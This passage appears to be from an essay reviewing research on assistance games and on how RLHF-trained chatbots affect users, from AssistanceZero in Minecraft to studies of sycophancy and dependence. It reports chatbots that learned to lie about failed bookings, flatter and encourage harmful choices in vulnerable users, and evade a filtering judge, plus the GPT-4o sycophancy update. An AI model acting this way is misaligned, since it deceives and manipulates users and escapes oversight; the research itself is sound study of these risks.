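In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant by solving an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and the assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see θ, the plan of the finished house. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

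A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. The shared reward depended partly on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the plan was often wrong. Early in training, the assistant learned most clearly that touching blocks loses points, so it built almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

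Their own method separates estimating the plan from choosing actions. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then simulates possible futures and scores them by their average reward across the plans that are likely under the network's estimates. With a simulated builder, this assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method.

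The assistant also needed a model of people to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared their behaviour with that of eight models. Models that only maximised reward, including one close to the noisily rational human of the earlier theory, predicted people badly. These models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with them performed worst. The best model to train with combined imitation of real players with some planning.

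Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others. One predicted what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does, and the other had received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. The results with a simulated builder were:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
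| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

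The experiment could not have revealed any influence on preferences, because participants were told what goal to pursue. The program set a plan at the start of each episode, never changed it, and showed it to participants as a transparent outline over the game. The study also did not include an assistant trained with the full RLHF method, so the paper's claim that assistance games remove an incentive for deception still rests on theory.

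Training also required the true θ, which the researchers knew because they supplied the plans. Nobody has such a plan for an ordinary chatbot user. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a simulated user a written task and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would still score badly unless it also fooled the judge.

### Training on approval

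Emmons and colleagues note that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends assistance games as a framework for analysing it. But unlike a CIRL robot, a chatbot trained on approval is rewarded for the approval itself, so it can increase its reward by misleading people even if their preferences never change.

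Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. It talked to users played by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the process several times. There were four settings:

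| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or suggest that the user not travel |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good mood after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
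| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, all the users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users and found that the chatbot still learned the behaviour when only 2% of them were vulnerable. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. A system that can tell its users apart gets the most approval by giving each group the responses that group rewards. The chatbot could identify vulnerable users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it, but it could also use other cues.

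Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data. It also improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which made a harmful system look safer. Using a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. This is a reason to be cautious about using a language model as the judge in an assistance game.

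These results show gaming of feedback. The advice setting comes closest to showing a change in preferences, because the chatbot changed what the simulated users chose to do. But the researchers had set up these users to enjoy the harmful action, and did not measure any lasting change in their preferences. Most of the training also optimized only one or two turns ahead. Attempts with up to ten turns were too unstable to show a clear increase in harm, so the study provides little evidence about the slow influence that the theorem on dynamic rewards predicts. The study also did not involve real users, though Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers.

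### An update that users liked

Something similar happened a few months later in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

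According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

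This is evidence of gaming outside the laboratory, but it is weaker than an experiment because OpenAI made several changes in the same update and called its explanation an early assessment. Users' approval may also have accurately reflected what they enjoyed. The company's account doesn't show that the update changed what anyone wanted.

### What flattery does to judgments and choices

Randomised studies can show how sycophantic assistants affect their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on personal conflicts. The 2026 version, published by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

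People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A chatbot trained on such reactions will learn to flatter.

The study shows a change in what people say about a conflict and what they say they will do about it. They may still have wanted to treat others fairly but believed they had already done so. This could count as a change in θ in the DR-MDP, where θ includes beliefs that affect a person's evaluations, but could leave θ unchanged in a CIRL game. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because the study had no group without a chatbot. Some of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

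Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group, and got a different result. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive those choices apart.

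The chatbot probably also supplied useful information, since it made people's answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. Compared with no chatbot, an even more sycophantic version no longer brought people's choices closer together, but it didn't push them further apart either. So flattery affects decisions, but good information can outweigh it. The changes in people's choices may not reflect changes in what they want, since better information can change a choice on its own.

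### Looking for changes in wants

Before most of this work, Carroll and colleagues tried to measure changes in preferences directly, in simulated users of a recommender system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. It compares the predicted preferences with reference points such as the users' initial preferences and those they would have developed with random recommendations. Recommenders penalized for moving preferences away from these reference points kept them closer. The experiment tested preference change only in simulated users that the researchers had programmed to have changeable preferences. The paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check against for real people.

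Longer studies of chatbots now provide some evidence about real people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day. On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask a chatbot was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

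This is a change in whom people say they want advice from. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured a similar preference before and after 28 days of using ChatGPT. Working with OpenAI, they randomly assigned people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The table shows how many people would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and how many with a human. People could choose both.

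| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because topics were assigned at random, the contrast between personal and impersonal conversations is good evidence that the content of the conversations caused the shift. But the analysis covered only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If those who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out, the shift would look larger than it was. The researchers also relied on what people said they would choose and did not track whom they actually turned to. Fang and colleagues analysed other outcomes from the same trial, and their updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About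 Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes. Heavier users fared worse, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

A defender of fixed preferences could accept Shi and colleagues' result and argue that people learned something about AI while their preferences stayed the same. In two of the group's shorter experiments, people shared an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had initially wanted a human also came to think much better of the AI's emotional support. They may have always wanted a supportive listener and learned that an AI could be one.

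That explanation fits less well with the results of Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. Yet the warm versions made people sadder to say goodbye, by 6 points on average, and this effect grew over the month. They also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

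Someone who discovers that she likes tea should enjoy it more as she asks for it more. In this study, enjoyment fell while the desire to continue grew, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that an assistant can change what people want, but the evidence is indirect because sadness at saying goodbye and stated intentions are imperfect measures of a preference. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some attachment may come with repeated use of any chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, found that people reported growing closeness over successive sessions whichever version they used.

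Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so their trial doesn't show that a system would learn to create such attachment to earn more reward. They did find that first impressions overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, which matters because developers typically train on short-term ratings. In their tests of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.
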